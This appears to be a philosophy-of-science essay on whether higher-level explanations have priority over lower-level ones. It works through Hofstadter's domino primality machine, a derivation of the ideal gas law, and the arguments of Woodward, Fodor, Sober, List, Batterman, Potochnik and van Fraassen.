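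Woodward later added a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the explanandum, X a higher-level variable and Y a lower-level one. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if interventions on X can change E but, once X is fixed, changing Y in ways compatible with X's value does not change E. In this sense, the particles of the peg are irrelevant to which hole it goes through, and a calculator's exact voltages are irrelevant to the number it displays.

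Explanatory priority requires that the lower-level description add nothing and that it leave something unexplained. Conditional irrelevance establishes only the first. The actual positions of the particles don't by themselves show what would happen to an aluminium peg, but someone who also knew the laws of physics could work this out, along with every other case, one peg at a time. A defender of the lower level can therefore say that the particles and the laws leave nothing out. Whether that defence is fair depends on how much calculation we assume the explainer can do.

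### Why is one domino still standing?

In his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of toppling dominoes. Chains of dominoes can branch, and one chain can knock a gap in another, so they could be used for logical operations and therefore for arithmetic. Hofstadter's machine factorizes whole numbers, and someone gives it 641.

Such a machine could divide 641 by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and check whether any division leaves no remainder. It can stop at 25, because if 641 were the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, the smaller one could not be more than the square root of 641, which is about 25.3. Only the nine primes up to 25 matter as divisors, since any number divisible by 4, for example, is also divisible by 2.

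| Divisor | Largest multiple up to 641 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 1 |
| 3 | 639 | 2 |
| 5 | 640 | 1 |
| 7 | 637 | 4 |
| 11 | 638 | 3 |
| 13 | 637 | 4 |
| 17 | 629 | 12 |
| 19 | 627 | 14 |
| 23 | 621 | 20 |

No remainder is zero, so 641 is prime. Suppose the builder has placed one domino at the end of a chain that starts to fall only if the machine finds a divisor. Why is this domino still standing when the run is over?

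In a domino network built to test whether 641 is prime, one domino is still standing. One explanation is that the domino before it never fell, because the one before that never fell either. Another is that 641 is prime. In *Going loopy over consciousness*, a Physics World review of Hofstadter's book, the physicist David Deutsch sees no escape from the argument that primality is the more fundamental explanation. He thinks it is arbitrary to assume that the physical explanation must come first.

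According to the review, Hofstadter later backs away from the argument, concluding that consciousness can't push matter around because physical law alone determines what matter does. Deutsch replies that physical laws don't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the mathematical explanation merely because numbers exert no force. But the dominoes do push one another, and physical laws describe how. Saying that both answers are explanations doesn't show that "641 is prime" explains more.

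Woodward's conditions provide a better argument. No intervention could stop 641 from being prime, but someone can enter a different number. If they enter 642, the first division leaves no remainder and the domino falls. If they enter 643, which is also prime, it stays up. The outcome depends on whether the number entered is prime. Plastic dominoes would give the same results as wooden ones, and so would a pocket calculator running the same search. A record of which dominoes fell is true and complete for a single run, but it doesn't show that these other machines would give the same result.

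### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed program explanation, an account of how a fact can explain an event without producing it. A higher-level property "programs for" an effect if its presence ensures, or makes it likely, that some lower-level process will produce that effect. The name comes from an analogy with computer programs. A program ensures that the machine runs electronic processes that yield the right output, although the program is not one of those processes.

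In List and Menzies's example, a flask of boiling water cracks. Particular molecular collisions produce the break, but the boiling made it more or less certain that some molecules would crack the glass. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the break. They can therefore accept that only the collisions do the breaking and still say that the boiling explains it.

The primality of 641 works in a similar way. It guarantees that no division in any correct search will leave a remainder of zero, even though it doesn't knock anything over or hold anything up. So nothing sets off the chain that leads to the last domino, whatever the details of the machine.

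The motion of the molecules realizes the boiling, but the dominoes don't realize the primality of 641, which would be prime even if nobody had ever built the machine. They realize a search for divisors. The full explanation therefore needs both the fact that 641 has no divisors other than 1 and itself and the fact that this arrangement of dominoes searches for divisors. The first fact belongs to mathematics, while the second is about the machine and could easily have been false.

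Jackson and Pettit don't think that a program explanation makes the lower-level one unnecessary. Clarke (2016), in *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, lists them among the philosophers who hold that each kind of explanation can provide understanding that the other doesn't. For the flask, this is plausible if we want to know why the glass broke at one spot and not another. If we only want to know why it broke at all, it's harder to see what the identities and paths of the molecules would add. So a program explanation can have priority, but not automatically.

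### A badly spaced domino

Suppose the builder has placed the last domino too far from its neighbour. Someone enters 629, which is 17 × 37. The search finds the divisor 17 and the final chain falls, but the neighbour doesn't reach the last domino, which stays up. Arithmetic can't explain this, because it implies that the domino should have fallen. The explanation is the gap, together with the length of a domino and the direction it falls.

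If someone enters 641 in the same faulty machine, the domino also stays up. "Because 641 is prime" sounds as good as it did before, but it no longer explains the result, since the domino would have stayed up for any number. We can't tell from this one run whether primality explains the result. We have to know more about the dominoes.

Some faults leave part of the mathematical explanation in place. Suppose the dominoes are well spaced until the machine has tried 7, but a gap then stops the search. The domino still falls if someone enters 642, but it wrongly stays up for 649, which is 11 × 59. It also stays up for 641, and explaining why requires both that no number from 2 to 7 divides 641 and that the gap then stopped the search.

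The claim that the domino stands because 641 is prime may not be quite accurate, even for a machine without faults. If the builder designed the search for divisors to stop at 25 whatever the input, the domino will also stay up for 841, which is 29 × 29. For this machine, the more exact explanation is that no number from 2 to 25 divides 641. The two explanations agree for every input from 26 to 840, so testing only three-digit numbers below 841 would not reveal the difference. A machine tests for primality itself only if it raises its upper limit for larger inputs.

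The higher-level explanation of a computer's output holds only if the machine implements the procedure that the explanation attributes to it. The explanation can then omit the physical details. If the machine departs from the procedure, physics explains the discrepancy.

### Which alternatives count?

Proportionality depends on what the cause could have been instead. Franklin-Hall argues that its defenders have chosen these alternatives too conveniently. In the pigeon case, they compare "red rather than not red" with "scarlet rather than not scarlet". She replaces the second contrast with "scarlet rather than cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect, and the explanation implies nothing false about either colour. This explanation meets Woodward's two-part condition as well as the one that cites red does.

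The same move is available for almost any event. For the peg, we can define a variable whose two values are the exact arrangement of its particles and the exact arrangement of the particles in a particular round peg narrow enough for the round hole. The outcome differs between the two values. If Franklin-Hall is right, proportionality as Woodward defined it gives no basis for choosing between levels.

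An obvious repair is to require that the values of the cause cover all the possibilities. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity. It rules out "scarlet rather than cyan", which leaves out green and purple. But she thinks it leads to explanations that are far too general. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or stimulated part of its brain with an electric current. "A red card, food, a tickle or a current" covers more possibilities than "a red card", so by exhaustivity it is the better explanation.

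She makes the same point about a shortage of rabbits. Ecologists would normally cite a rise in the number of foxes, but a flood, hunters, an outbreak of rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens could also have caused it. An exhaustive explanation would have to be that one of these things happened, and no ecologist would be satisfied with that.

Franklin-Hall then considers adding a preference for stability. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. The pigeon needs light to see the red card and may need moving air to smell the food. The long list of causes depends on all these conditions together, so it is less stable than "a red card" alone. One might hope that the two preferences balance at a sensible level, since exhaustivity favors higher-level explanations and stability favors lower-level ones.

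She argues that they don't, because we can write the background conditions into the list, with entries such as a red card in good light or food in moving air, until nothing is missing. The resulting variable has two values, covers every possibility and depends on no background conditions, so there is nothing left to trade off. Someone who uses it to explain the pecking says little more than that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

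Her objection also applies to a different way of comparing levels, in which the lower-level account describes the mechanism inside a black box. Woodward originally held that the deepest explanation is the one that lets us answer the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By this standard the domino-by-domino account must be deeper, because it lets us answer every question that the primality account does, and also work out what would happen if someone moved a domino.

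### How well do the replies work?

Conditional irrelevance helps with the last of these points. Answering more questions is a virtue in a general theory of the machine, but the extra answers may be irrelevant to what we want to explain. If the dominoes are working and we want to know why the last one stands for 641 and falls for 642, an account of what a gap would have done adds nothing, though it matters a great deal if we want to know how reliable the machine is. Conditional irrelevance is less help against "scarlet rather than cyan", because once we know that the card is scarlet, its exact shade of scarlet makes no difference either.

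Franklin-Hall considers a reply that replaces the long list with a network of separate causes. One variable represents whether the card is red, another whether there is food, and so on. The network covers every possibility, while the explanation of this particular peck cites only the red card. She answers that a network could just as well use "scarlet rather than cyan" for the card, so red loses its advantage. Moreover, if networks are allowed, the best one will include every hidden mechanism, down to the lowest level.

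She also discusses two ways to limit which variables an explanation may use. The first is to admit only variables that track natural properties, a notion associated with the philosopher David Lewis. This would exclude "a red card, food, a tickle or a current", but philosophers would probably decide which higher-level properties are natural by looking at those scientists already use. The second, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. We can change what someone does much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which may be why we favour psychological explanations of behaviour. Franklin-Hall finds this too dependent on the tools people happen to have, and notes that astrophysicists explain things nobody can manipulate.

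Her own suggestion, to limit the possibilities an explanation has to cover, seems the most promising, although she doubts that anyone can easily do this in a principled way. The explanandum can set some of the limits. Suppose the trainer asks why the pigeon pecked at this card and not at the previous one, and wants an answer that holds for every card in the pack. The answer must cover all the colours in the pack, which rules out "scarlet rather than cyan". It need not cover food, tickles or electric currents, because the trainer varied only the cards. Among the remaining answers, proportionality favours "red".

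This is how people ordinarily ask for explanations, and it also gives the right results for the dominoes. The answer is primality if the cases are different numbers in a working machine, but it has to mention spacing if they include machines with gaps. However, priority now depends on which range of cases the question is about. Franklin-Hall is therefore right that Woodward's conditions alone don't determine the best level until someone has specified the range.

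Another difficulty, even when the range is fixed, is that a list of lower-level terms can cover the same cases as a higher-level term. "Red" covers the same cards as "scarlet, crimson, cardinal or rouge", if the list continues until it includes every red shade in the pack. Clarke discusses this problem with a strip of litmus paper that turns red in a solution of hydrochloric acid. The higher-level explanation is that the solution is acidic, and the lower-level explanation is that it is a solution of hydrochloric acid. But we could also say that it is a solution of hydrochloric acid, or of sulphuric acid, or of any of the other possible acids. This long disjunction is true in exactly the same cases as "acidic", so it seems to be as general and as proportional as the higher-level explanation while using only lower-level terms.

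Defenders of the higher level can't dismiss the disjunction because it may be infinitely long, since, as Clarke points out, they usually claim that higher-level explanations are irreplaceable in principle, and not just for creatures with limited memories. He identifies four other responses: deny that lower-level states fix the higher-level ones, deny that a disjunction of lower-level states is itself lower-level, deny that an explanation is lower-level just because it refers only to lower-level states, or argue that the disjunction is less abstract after all. Clarke argues that the last fails, and that whether some of the others succeed depends on what "lower" means.

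For the peg, the disjunction would list every arrangement of particles that amounts to a rigid cube of the right size. Someone with the list could check whether a given peg's arrangement was on it. But she would not learn from the list what the arrangements have in common, and to compile it she would need to know already that size, shape and rigidity mattered. This is a good reason for people to prefer the geometrical explanation, but it doesn't show that an explainer who could survey the whole list at once would be missing anything.

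### Potochnik's doubts about levels

Potochnik objects to the argument from generality for a different reason. She accepts that lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones and that multiple realizability is common. But she denies that higher-level explanations are usually more general than the lower-level explanations they compete with, since scientists rarely state those lower-level explanations in terms of what realizes the higher-level facts.

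When someone puts a dollar bill into a vending machine and gets a candy bar, the physical facts that make this an economic exchange go well beyond the movements of the bill and the candy. Potochnik imagines a marooned explorer who throws her cash into the wind just as her companion hands her their last candy bar. She gives up a dollar and gets a candy bar, but no one has sold anything. For the vending machine to count as selling, similar bills must circulate in the right circumstances and the machine must operate on behalf of some business. No physicist studying the machine would include all these facts in an explanation.

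Garfinkel's rabbit example has the same problem. The number of foxes in an area doesn't supervene on the position of one rabbit relative to one fox, so the encounter does not realize the high fox population. Genes are another example. Biologists can explain the evolution of a trait by its advantages in a certain environment or by how the relevant genes spread through a population. One model of the first kind explains when reproduction begins in the life cycles of very many species, although their genes differ. One model of the second kind explains how an advantageous trait that depends on two genes evolves, whatever makes it advantageous. Each model covers cases the other does not, so neither is simply more general.

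This objection doesn't apply to the peg and the dominoes, because a complete description of the peg's particles includes whatever constitutes its size, shape and rigidity, and one of the dominoes includes whatever makes them carry out a search. But these cases are unusually clear-cut, and the objection limits how much we can infer from them about biology or economics.

Potochnik's second objection is that the information that matters depends on why people are asking. Developmental biologists who want to know why humans have large brains look for the pathways by which an embryo builds a large brain. Evolutionary ecologists look for the environmental pressures that made large brains an advantage. She doesn't think that specifying a contrast removes the difference, because both groups may be asking why humans have large brains rather than small ones. She regards giving the groups different explananda,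 one about how large brains develop and the other about how they evolved, as a covert way of saying which causes they are interested in.

That may be true, but it does little to weaken the idea of explanatory priority. Whether we count a research interest as part of the explanandum or as something separate that helps to select the answer, one description can explain everything the other does and more, given that interest. Potochnik's argument does rule out a general claim that higher-level explanations are better, as well as a general claim that lower-level ones are.

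She still thinks abstraction is valuable. In her view, the right type of generality always improves an explanation, because leaving out a detail indicates that it doesn't matter and draws attention to what does. The right type depends on the causal pattern researchers are studying. She finds talk of "levels" somewhat forced and prefers to speak of different approaches that cite different causes. In her more recent chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection, she argues for giving up the levels framework altogether. The collection's introduction mentions another sceptic, Eronen, who would replace levels with separate notions of scale and composition.

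It seems reasonable to speak of levels only when a map of List's kind connects the two descriptions, and to follow Potochnik in other cases. Someone who claims that a psychological explanation has priority over a neural one should therefore first check that the neural account describes what realizes the psychological state. If it describes some other cause of the same behaviour, both explanations may be needed, just as explaining a crash may require both the wet road and the angry driver.

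## Can the lower level explain the higher one?

Geometry explains why a square peg won't go through a round hole only if the peg is rigid, and it doesn't explain why wood is rigid. Reductionists hold that higher-level facts and laws always have a lower-level explanation, ultimately in physics. Their case looks strongest for gases, where a one-line law can be derived from facts about molecules in five steps.

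### The gas law from molecular motion

For one mole of gas, about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, the ideal gas law is PV = RT, where P is the pressure in pascals, V the volume in cubic metres, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant, 8.314. At 300 K and a volume of 0.0249 cubic metres, the pressure is 8.314 × 300 / 0.0249, or about 100,000 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure.

The derivation of the law starts with N molecules of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length s. The molecules are tiny, don't attract one another, and bounce off the walls without losing speed.

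1. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ.
2. It then travels a distance of 2s, to the far wall and back, before it hits the right-hand wall again. It therefore hits vₓ/2s times a second and exerts an average force of 2mvₓ × vₓ/2s = mvₓ²/s.
3. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is s². For all N molecules, P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/s³, where the angle brackets mean an average. Since s³ is the volume, PV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩.
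4. The molecules move in all directions equally, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩. The average kinetic energy is ½m⟨v²⟩, so PV is two thirds of N times that energy.
5. In a gas at temperature T, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is (3/2)kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.381 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Therefore PV = NkT. For one mole, Nk equals R, and this is the ideal gas law.

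The two descriptions give the same pressure. A 24.9-litre cube has sides of 29.2 centimetres. Nitrogen molecules at 300 K typically move at about 517 metres a second, with a component of about 300 metres a second towards or away from any given wall. Such a molecule hits the right-hand wall about 510 times a second. A mole of them exerts a force of about 8,500 newtons on a wall of 0.085 square metres, which is a pressure of about 100,000 pascals.

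The molecules' mass doesn't appear in the result. Helium atoms have about a seventh of the mass of nitrogen molecules, but at the same temperature they move about 2.6 times as fast. They hit the walls more often and more gently, and the two differences cancel. The derivation therefore explains why one law covers different gases, which the law itself doesn't explain.

This derivation needs more than Newton's laws. If all the molecules flew back and forth between the same two walls, they would obey Newton's laws but violate step 4, and there would be no pressure on the other four walls. Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, count a theory as reduced if its equations and quantities can be constructed from those of another theory, possibly with extra assumptions. Their main example is statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave in bulk. To construct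 it from the mechanics of single particles, physicists have to coarse-grain, or discard detail, and make an assumption about the initial state. The coarse-graining also has to "mesh" with the motion of the particles, meaning that the discarded details must not affect how the remaining quantities change. Most ways of discarding detail fail this test. Even a good one fails eventually, because an isolated system left for long enough returns arbitrarily close to its earlier state, while the higher-level equations imply that it never will.

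### What the law explains and what the molecules explain

The derivation answers the question of why the gas law holds. Here the lower level clearly comes first, since the law can't explain itself.

Now suppose someone slowly pushes in a piston until the gas fills 12.45 litres, while a water bath keeps it at 300 K. The pressure rises to about 200,000 pascals. The law explains why it doubled rather than staying the same or tripling. The amount of gas and the temperature didn't change, so PV didn't change either, and half the volume means twice the pressure. A record of the paths of 6.02 × 10²³ molecules would add nothing to this explanation. Each molecule now has half as far to travel and so hits the piston twice as often, but this is step 2 again, and it explains why pressure depends on volume in this way in any gas.

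The ideal gas law fails if someone squeezes the same mole of nitrogen into 0.06 litres. It predicts a pressure of about 42 million pascals, whereas Johannes van der Waals's more accurate equation, which for one mole is (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, gives about 79 million. The constant b corrects for the volume that the molecules exclude one another from, about 0.039 litres for nitrogen, and a corrects for their attraction. At 0.06 litres, the molecules have only about a third of the volume left to move in, which alone would raise the pressure to about 117 million pascals, but their attraction lowers it by about 38 million. At 24.9 litres, each correction is only about 0.2%, and the two work in opposite directions. Molecules therefore explain both why the law fails at high density and why it works so well in an ordinary room.

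Van der Waals's equation is a higher-level law, because it has no variables for individual molecules and chemists can find its constants a and b by measuring pressures. So a higher-level description can predict how far the ideal gas law will be off. But explaining why it is off requires mentioning that molecules take up space and attract one another.

### Fodor's argument from money

In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) argued that most sciences do not reduce to physics in this way. The special sciences are all those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. Fodor was arguing against Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes as the best-developed theory of reduction at the time. Suppose a special science has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. On Nagel's account, reducing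 this law requires a physical law that P₁ events bring about P₂ events, and two "bridge laws" that connect S₁ with P₁ and S₂ with P₂. Step 5 of the gas derivation is a bridge law because it connects temperature with kinetic energy.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. A bridge law would have to state in physical terms what all monetary exchanges have in common. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve a signature on a cheque. Fodor accepts that each exchange is a physical event, and even that an enormous list of physical descriptions, joined by "or", might cover every exchange that ever takes place. But he thinks it would be an accident on a cosmic scale if that list picked out a natural kind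 (roughly, the sort of category that appears in laws).

It matters whether the description is a natural kind because, Fodor argues, joining two laws with "or" doesn't make a third. Sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and friction causes heat. Both are laws, but he denies that it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. So if the only physical counterpart of "monetary exchange" is a long list of alternatives, the bridge statement isn't a law, and Gresham's law doesn't reduce to physics.

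Fodor's argument does not rule out reducing the gas law, although temperature is multiply realizable too. An immense number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature, but they all have the same average kinetic energy, which physicists can use in laws without listing the arrangements. In Fodor's argument, reduction therefore fails because the realizers have no lower-level property in common, not merely because there are many of them.

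Even different kinds of money may share a property one level down. People who trade in beads and people who trade in coins both prefer to part with whichever money they value less. This preference explains Gresham's law in terms of psychology, although the same problem arises again in reducing psychology to neuroscience.

How often do realizers differ in this way? *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that the evidence for multiple realizability, especially of mental states by brain states, is much weaker than Fodor assumed. Rosenberg (2001) thinks that natural selection makes multiple realizability ubiquitous in biology and the human sciences, but that the realizers will eventually differ enough in their effects to interfere with strict laws.

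Fodor expected such exceptions. Economists could avoid them by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalizations about money as such. They accept the exceptions instead, and a lower-level science explains them, as the size of molecules explains why the gas law fails. Fodor also thought that the main purpose of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and that scientists can do this without bridge laws.

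### Sober's reply

Sober does not see why a list of alternatives can't explain. Let P and Q be higher-level properties, A₁ to Aₙ all the possible realizers of P, and B₁ to Bₙ all those of Q. His derivation of a higher-level law then goes as follows:

1. Anything that has A₁ comes to have B₁, anything that has A₂ comes to have B₂, and so on.
2. So anything that has A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ comes to have B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
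3. Something has P exactly when it has one of the As, and Q exactly when it has one of the Bs.
4. So anything that has P comes to have Q.

Fodor would object that the second and third lines aren't laws. Sober answers that if the premises are physically necessary, so is the conclusion, and he finds it hard to believe that the higher-level law remains unexplained just because the derivation contains the word "or". He also doubts that the ban on disjunctive laws has a clear meaning. The law that water boils above 100°C at a given pressure can be restated as saying that water boils if it is at 101°C or 102°C and so on. One could reply that boiling is the same process at all these temperatures, whereas different realizers of P may produce Q in different ways. Sober agrees, but sees no reason why a law couldn't cover different processes.

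Fodor admits that his ban is "not strictly mandatory". He keeps it because without it he would need a new account of natural kinds. Sober compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager because it gives a reason to want the ban to be correct but no evidence that it is.

Sober's argument about smoking also applies here: a lower-level explanation can be less general than a higher-level one without being worse. He adds that physics has a generality of its own, because physicists use the same basic theory for minds, markets and rocks. He also describes a sense in which physics is complete and other sciences are not:

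Pr(later event | physical facts now and higher-level facts now) = Pr(later event | physical facts now).

In words, once we know all the physical facts at a given time, learning the higher-level facts doesn't change the probability of anything that happens later. This follows from supervenience, so Fodor and Putnam have to accept it too. If we swap "physical" and "higher-level", the equation usually fails, as it does for the smoker whose risk depends on which carcinogen she inhaled. The swapped equation very nearly holds for a gas in equilibrium. Once we know the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature, the positions of its molecules hardly affect what pressure we should expect.

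I think Sober is right that his derivation explains why the higher-level law is true. But it doesn't explain why so many different As all lead to some realizer of Q, since each link in its first line is a separate fact. Gases agree because the mass cancels, but agreement among unrelated mechanisms could still look like a coincidence.

### Could the lower level lack the words?

List argues that supervenience doesn't guarantee reducibility even in principle. Translating a higher-level fact into lower-level terms requires a lower-level sentence that is true in exactly the states in the fact's supervenience base. Supervenience guarantees that this set of states exists, but not that any sentence describes it.

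List assumes that there are infinitely many possible lower-level states and that the lower-level language is countable, meaning its sentences could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. English and the usual languages of logic are countable because each of their sentences is a finite string of symbols from a limited stock.

It follows that there are more sets of states than sentences. We can pair each numbered sentence with a different state and build a set that contains a state exactly when its paired sentence is false of it. Sentence 1 doesn't describe this set, because it is true of state 1 only if state 1 is not in the set. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence in the list, and the list contains every sentence in the language, so no sentence describes the set. The mathematician Georg Cantor invented this method, which can also be used to show that all but a countable number of the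 sets have no sentence that describes them.

List concludes that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if every higher-level sentence had a lower-level equivalent. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the count alone. Higher-level languages are also countable, so only countably many sets need translating, and there are enough lower-level sentences for each set to have one. The count would make translation unlikely only if higher-level sentences picked out sets more or less at random, and they plainly don't. For example, "The gas is at 300 K" has infinitely many realizers, yet the short sentence "The average kinetic energy of the molecules is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules" covers them all. Scientists may well have adopted many of their higher-level concepts because the states they group together have something physical in common.

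List's argument also doesn't apply to finite systems. An engineer could write one very long sentence listing all 65,536 sets of voltage readings on the calculator's wires that count as a 7. This translation would be useless in practice, as List himself says of some translations. His argument does show that supervenience alone doesn't imply reducibility. To show that a particular higher-level fact is irreducible, one would have to examine that fact.

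A lack of translations also wouldn't rule out every lower-level explanation. Someone might be able to explain how each realizer of P leads to a realizer of Q without having a single sentence that covers all the realizers.

### Steel and the scales in between

The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman thinks that bottom-up explanations leave something out. He points out that scientists predict the behaviour of materials using multiscale models, which combine descriptions at several sizes, rather than by starting with atoms and scaling up. He takes this as a reason to reject reductionism. Alexander Franklin describes this argument and replies to it in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection.

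A steel rail is one of the main examples. Atoms in steel form a lattice, and a model that assumes the lattice is regular throughout predicts that steel is far more brittle than it is. Real steel contains dislocations, which are places where the lattice is irregular. When something strikes the rail, the dislocations move and absorb energy that would otherwise break the bonds between atoms. Steel can also contain a hard compound called cementite, which dislocations can't cross, so steel can be brittle where too many dislocations pile up against it. These processes happen on scales between a single atom and the whole rail, and an average over a small regular patch of atoms leaves them out.

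Franklin agrees that scaling up from atoms is a bad method. But he thinks the lower level can still explain why the multiscale model works, by showing why its variables are stable when most of the atomic details change. For dislocations, he uses a standard model in which two effects compete. The misfit between displaced atoms tends to make a dislocation narrower, while the elastic strain in the surrounding lattice tends to make it wider. The balance between them determines its width. The stress needed to move it is proportional to

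exp(−2πd / ((1 − ν)b)),

where d is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, b is the size of the dislocation's step, and ν is an elastic constant, about 0.3 for many metals. With that value, lowering d/b from 1 to 0.7 makes the required stress about fifteen times as great. Metals have a high d/b, so their dislocations move easily and the metal bends. In ceramics d/b is low, and the material cracks before the dislocations can move. Most other facts about the atoms hardly matter.

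Batterman is right that the explanation needs more than the lower level if the lower level means only the laws for a few atoms in a perfect lattice. But a complete description of all the atoms in the rail already includes every dislocation, because a dislocation is just an arrangement of atoms. Franklin's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that atomic physics cannot account for dislocations. He concedes that some numbers in the model may come from measurement or from models at other scales, and that only further research can show whether such explanations are always available.

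Batterman has a better case when the question is why different materials behave alike. For example, some fluids and magnets follow the same mathematical laws near the temperatures where they change phase. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly coarse-graining a system and tracking which details still matter. A complete description of one magnet wouldn't reveal the similarity, because the explanation depends on comparing many possible systems. But the descriptions being compared can still be lower-level ones, so this isn't a reason to give up on lower-level physics.

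### Why are there any higher-level laws?

The renormalization group works for only a few regularities. Batterman himself doubts that it could explain what "and"-gates have in common, since people could build these logical devices from silicon, water pipes, or cats, mice and cheese. In another chapter of the collection, Harjit Bhogal mainly objects that such explanations would leave something out even if physicists found a method for every case.

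Bhogal argues that separate explanations of the laws of economics, geology and immunology wouldn't explain why a world of particles has so many higher-level laws. Similarly, if a coin landed heads 100 times in a row, a physicist could explain each toss from the way the coin left the thumb, but we would still want to know why they all came up heads. Bhogal takes a real example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In London, more boys than girls were born in every year from 1623 to 1705. Even if we traced the physical causes of each conception and added up the results, the regularity would still look like a gigantic coincidence.

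This objection applies to Sober's derivation when the realizers have nothing in common, and to the special-science laws taken as a whole. It doesn't apply to the gas law alone, because its derivation covers every dilute gas at once.

Bhogal's own answer is that if any grouping of things counts as a property, there are so many properties that some will always fit simple generalizations. For example, if we define F as a property that everything in the actual world has, "everything is F" is true, but it doesn't interest scientists because F is artificial. The question is then why natural properties, the ones suitable for scientific laws and explanations, obey regularities. Bhogal suggests that part of what makes a higher-level property natural is that it appears in simple and informative regularities, or belongs to a cluster of properties that explain one another, as prices, demand and supply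 do. If so, it's no surprise that natural properties obey regularities.

This seems to me only half an answer. It explains why the properties scientists study are the ones with laws, but not why any properties have laws that are informative and keep holding in new cases. We can imagine a world of particles where the only simple generalizations are like "everything is F", and the definition of "natural" doesn't explain why our world is different. Bhogal offers only a sketch, and says one version of it may not succeed.

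### Does the law lose its priority?

Suppose physicists could derive every higher-level law from the lower level. One might then argue that since the molecules explain the gas law, and the gas law explains why the pressure doubled, the molecules are the real explanation of the doubling and the law is only an intermediate step.

Even if the molecules explain why the pressure doubled, that wouldn't remove the law's priority, which depends on whether they add anything to the law's explanation. Once we know that the volume halved while the temperature and the amount of gas stayed the same, no further fact about the molecules changes the answer. The derivation is our best evidence for this, because it shows that the molecules' masses and individual paths don't affect the result. A lower-level explanation can therefore support a law's priority by showing which details can be ignored. This fits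 well with Franklin's view that reductive explanations explain why a model's variables work, not the particular events that the model explains.

Robertson and Wilson distinguish two kinds of reduction, which helps to show when a law loses its explanatory role. In a "horizontal" reduction, a newer theory replaces an older one about the same subject. For example, Newton's rule for adding velocities is only an approximation to Einstein's, and the two give different answers to the same question. In a "vertical" reduction, the higher-level theory leaves out detail and has a different subject from the lower-level one, so the two don't compete, and the higher-level theory can keep explanatory power of its own. The ideal gas law is related vertically to the theory of molecules and horizontally to van der Waals's equation. At 0.06 litres, van der Waals's equation, which is also a higher-level law,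 replaces it as the explanation of the pressure.

The ideal gas law has priority only where the assumptions of its derivation hold, and only for some questions. If a sensor is small enough to register the impacts of single molecules, the law can't explain why the sensor's reading jumped at one moment and not the next.

The law also has to explain something the molecular account leaves out, and the gas is like the peg in this respect. A record of the molecules in one box of nitrogen doesn't show that helium would have doubled its pressure too. Someone who knows the whole derivation can show this, but that derivation ends with the gas law.

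## Does the answer depend on what the explainer knows?

Whether a list of particles fully explains a peg seems to depend on who has the list. A physicist with unlimited computation could work out everything about the peg from it, while a carpenter could learn nothing. They differ in their knowledge state, which covers both the facts people already have and what they can work out from them. Someone can have the facts without knowing what follows from them. For example, an archivist may hold every census return for a country and still not know its population, because nobody has added them up.

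### Explanations as answers

Some philosophers of science think the audience belongs in the definition of explanation. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic (the fact to be explained), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives), and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of answer the questioner wants. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" can be a request for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (blood brings oxygen to the tissues).

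The questioner and the audience also share a background of accepted theory and information. A why-question arises for them only if this background implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. "Why does the calculator show 12 rather than 13?" doesn't arise for someone who hasn't seen the display.

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how probable it is and partly by how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives. Favouring is hard to measure because anyone who asks why the display shows 12 already knows that it does, so no answer can make 12 more probable for her. She has to set aside some of what she knows before weighing the answer. He admits that neither he nor earlier writers can say much about which part to set aside.

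He also compares each answer with its rivals. At one university the admission rate was lower for women than for men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to help explain why Janet was rejected. But women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people, and within each department the two rates were about the same. Once someone knows that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no difference to her chances. This is a probabilistic version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

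In a ghost story, van Fraassen suggests that a change of context can even reverse an explanation. A guest complains about the long shadow a tower casts over his host's terrace. The host explains the shadow by the height of the tower, which he built 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A maid later tells the guest that the host had killed another maid, whom he loved, and that he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset. On her account, the shadow seems to explain the height.

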